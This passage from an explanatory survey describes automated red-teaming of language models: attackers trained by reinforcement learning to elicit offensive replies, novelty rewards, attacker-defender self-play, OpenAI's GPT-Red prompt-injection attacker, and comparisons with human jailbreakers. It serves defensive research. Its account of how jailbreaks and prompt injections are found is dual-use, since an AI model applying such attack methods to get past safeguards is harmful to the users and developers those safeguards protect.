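The programme's results also depend on who took part. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

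Human attacks still played a role in building the system, though a smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues compared versions of the probe and classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges with human attackers, none of whose attacks had been used in training. Vidgen and colleagues had held out some annotators for the same reason. Training the probe on more than about a quarter of the generated examples brought no improvement.

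### Using one language model to attack another

Written rules can specify what a program should attack, but not which attacks work. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at the AI laboratory DeepMind used the target's failures to guide the attacker. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* first used Gopher to write attacks without training it for the task. Given the start of a list of questions to ask someone, Gopher continued the list and produced half a million questions. A classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive. No person wrote any of the attack questions, but the classifier had learned from conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots.

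The researchers then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. For a question x and the chatbot's reply y, the attacker received

reward = −log(1 − r(x, y))

where r is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is offensive. The reward is about 0.7 when r is 50% and 4.6 when r is 99%. Training makes well-rewarded questions more likely. A penalty discouraged the attacker from drifting too far from its original way of writing.

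With a weak penalty, more than 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as effective and as varied as 2,598 questions written by paid human attackers. Offensive wording appeared in 36% of the human-written questions, compared with at most 19% of those from attackers trained by reinforcement learning, so the human and trained attackers probably each exposed failures that the other missed.

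### Paying the attacker for variety

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons why trained attackers repeat themselves. Reinforcement learning favours whatever gets the highest reward, so an attacker that finds one reliable attack keeps using it. The attacker also has no incentive to look for another, because repeating an attack earns the same reward as using it the first time. The penalty for drifting only keeps the attacker close to its starting point, so it doesn't help much.

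The proposed remedy adds payments for novelty:

total reward = R(y) − β × D + Σᵢ λᵢBᵢ(x)

R(y) measures how harmful the reply is, and D measures how far the attacker has drifted. Each Bᵢ(x) measures how new the attack is in some respect, such as wording or meaning, and falls as the attacker repeats itself. The weights β and λᵢ set how much each part counts. Suppose a success is worth 1 point, an old attack works 90% of the time and has no novelty left, and a new attack works 40% of the time and has a novelty of 1. The old attack scores higher until the weight on novelty exceeds 0.5.

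An attacker rewarded for novelty can also get that reward by writing gibberish. *RedRFT* (2025) compares five attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Four are rewarded for variety, and two of those four also have a limit on gibberish. OpenAI describes a similar problem with automated attackers, which often either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this by first generating a varied set of goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then learns to pursue whichever goal it receives, so no single trick will pass all the tests.

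The problem persists with more recent models. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), successful attacks from a small model without attack training were slightly more varied than those from the best of the trained attackers. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, so a developer doesn't necessarily have to choose between success and variety.

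### Training the attacker and defender together

Repeatedly retraining the target model can have the same effect as rewarding attackers for variety, because an attack stops working once the target has learned to resist it. Wallace and colleagues relied on this when they retrained the target after each of their 20 rounds with human writers. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) updated the target continuously, using one model as both attacker and defender.

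In each game, the attacker receives a plain request from the WildJailbreak data, harmful half of the time, and rewrites it. A harmful request should become better disguised, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless. The defender replies, and a third model judges whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the defender refused. With h as the stake for harm and f as the stake for refusing correctly, the defender's reward is:

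| Prompt | Defender's reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | h + f |
| Harmful | Answers safely without refusing | h − f |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −h − f |
| Harmless | Answers normally | h + f |
| Harmless | Refuses | h − f |

The attacker receives the opposite amount, so it can gain from a needless refusal as well as from a harmful answer. It also gets a bonus if rewriting the prompt doesn't change whether it is harmful. Both players get a small reward for using the right format.

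Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this game, the defender replies safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. Suppose the judge scores each reply from −1 to 1, with harmful replies below 0 and a plain refusal at exactly 0. The defender can guarantee an average of 0 by always refusing, so it must average at least 0 at equilibrium. If any prompt still drew a harmful reply, the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below 0, so no such prompt can exist. The result doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" only means that the judge scores the reply at 0 or above.

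Training the defender alongside the attacker made the attacks much more varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, but when both trained together, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

The effect on the defender is harder to interpret. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B, with and without extra training on ordinary conversation. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the model's replies to those of a reference model.

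| Training | Machine-written jailbreaks that worked | Jailbreaks collected online that worked | Ordinary replies preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary conversation | 50.5% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary conversation | 37.2% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

Training with self-play alone gave the best protection but made ordinary replies much worse. Adding ordinary conversation to the training fixed the replies but weakened the protection somewhat. In this more useful version, self-play still protected better than training on fixed attacks against machine-written jailbreaks, but not against jailbreaks collected online, which are closer to what real attackers send. A program that adapted its attack over several messages broke this version in 66% of cases, down from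 76% before training, and no people attacked the finished models.

OpenAI applied the idea on a much larger scale in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), training an attacker with about as much computation as the company uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a production model. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed where a model will read them, such as in an email or on a web page. It can edit only material that a real attacker might control, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. It earns a reward if a valid attack succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.

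In early trials with only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The team therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths, so that it had to look for the weaknesses of each. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that an early version found for one defender often failed against the others.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's post announcing the system, one version of GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. GPT-5.6 resisted fewer attacks when the researchers held back the strongest attacks and whole kinds of task from training, between just over 50% and 89% depending on the test.

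### How trained attackers compare with people

In late 2025, people still seemed to be better attackers than automated methods. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, called human attackers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a particular defence. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. Automated attacks that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people broke every scenario they faced, while a fixed set of old attacks broke none.

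By July 2026, OpenAI's trained attacker, GPT-Red, was outperforming the people it was compared with. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people even when it had to submit an attack without testing it first.

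The size of the gap depends partly on the conditions. Contestants divided their efforts among 13 models and competed for prizes, so a professional team concentrating on GPT-5.1 would presumably have done better than 13%. The scenarios also fixed the attack's goal and location in advance, and the *GPT-Red* paper notes that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not. Within a fixed scenario, though, current evidence suggests that the trained attacker does much better.

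*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* found a similar division of strengths in the Crucible challenges. Automated attacks succeeded more often on most tasks, especially those that rewarded systematic search, while people sometimes did better on tasks that called for a creative approach. Users chose whether to automate, so differences in their skill may explain part of the result.

Human ideas can also improve an automated attacker. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that picks from a library of attack methods. Against Llama 3.1 70B, it succeeded 75% of the time with methods devised by people, 78% with methods proposed by a language model, and 82% with both.

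The clearest advantage of programs is their lower cost. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that successful attacks on an AI agent cost an average of no more than $0.10 each to generate. The successful human attacks described earlier cost from about $2.80 each in prize money to $52 each in expert fees. The targets differed, so these figures don't give an exact ratio. A developer who trains a model like GPT-Red must also pay for an enormous amount of computation first, but can then generate another thousand attacks for very little money.

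### From writing training data to testing defences

OpenAI says that human attackers produce valuable examples but can't supply the volume and variety that training needs. In Anthropic's programme, for example, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found one serious jailbreak. At the first programme's average payout of about $20 an hour, it would have cost roughly $35,000, far too much for one training example.

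A human-written attack can be worth the money as a test result. After attackers showed that they could hide a request's meaning from one classifier and a reply's meaning from another, Anthropic changed the design so that a single classifier reads both. This blocked part of a class of attacks, which adding the attackers' sentences to the training data might not have done. A failed attack is also informative if the attacker was capable and had a good reason to keep trying.

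Testing also needs people who attack in different ways from the program that generated the training data. GPT-5.6's 0.05% failure rate shows that it had learned to resist GPT-Red, but a person may try something GPT-Red never did. A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was the hardest for people to break in Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, though it isn't known how much of this robustness came from training against automated attackers.

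Good testers may become harder to find if programs take over the routine work. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation could limit people's chances to develop skill as attackers, and argues for tools that support their judgement instead of replacing it. The outside experts who broke Anthropic's third system had both skill and automated tools, and they found universal jailbreaks that participants in the reward programme had missed in 569,000 attempts.
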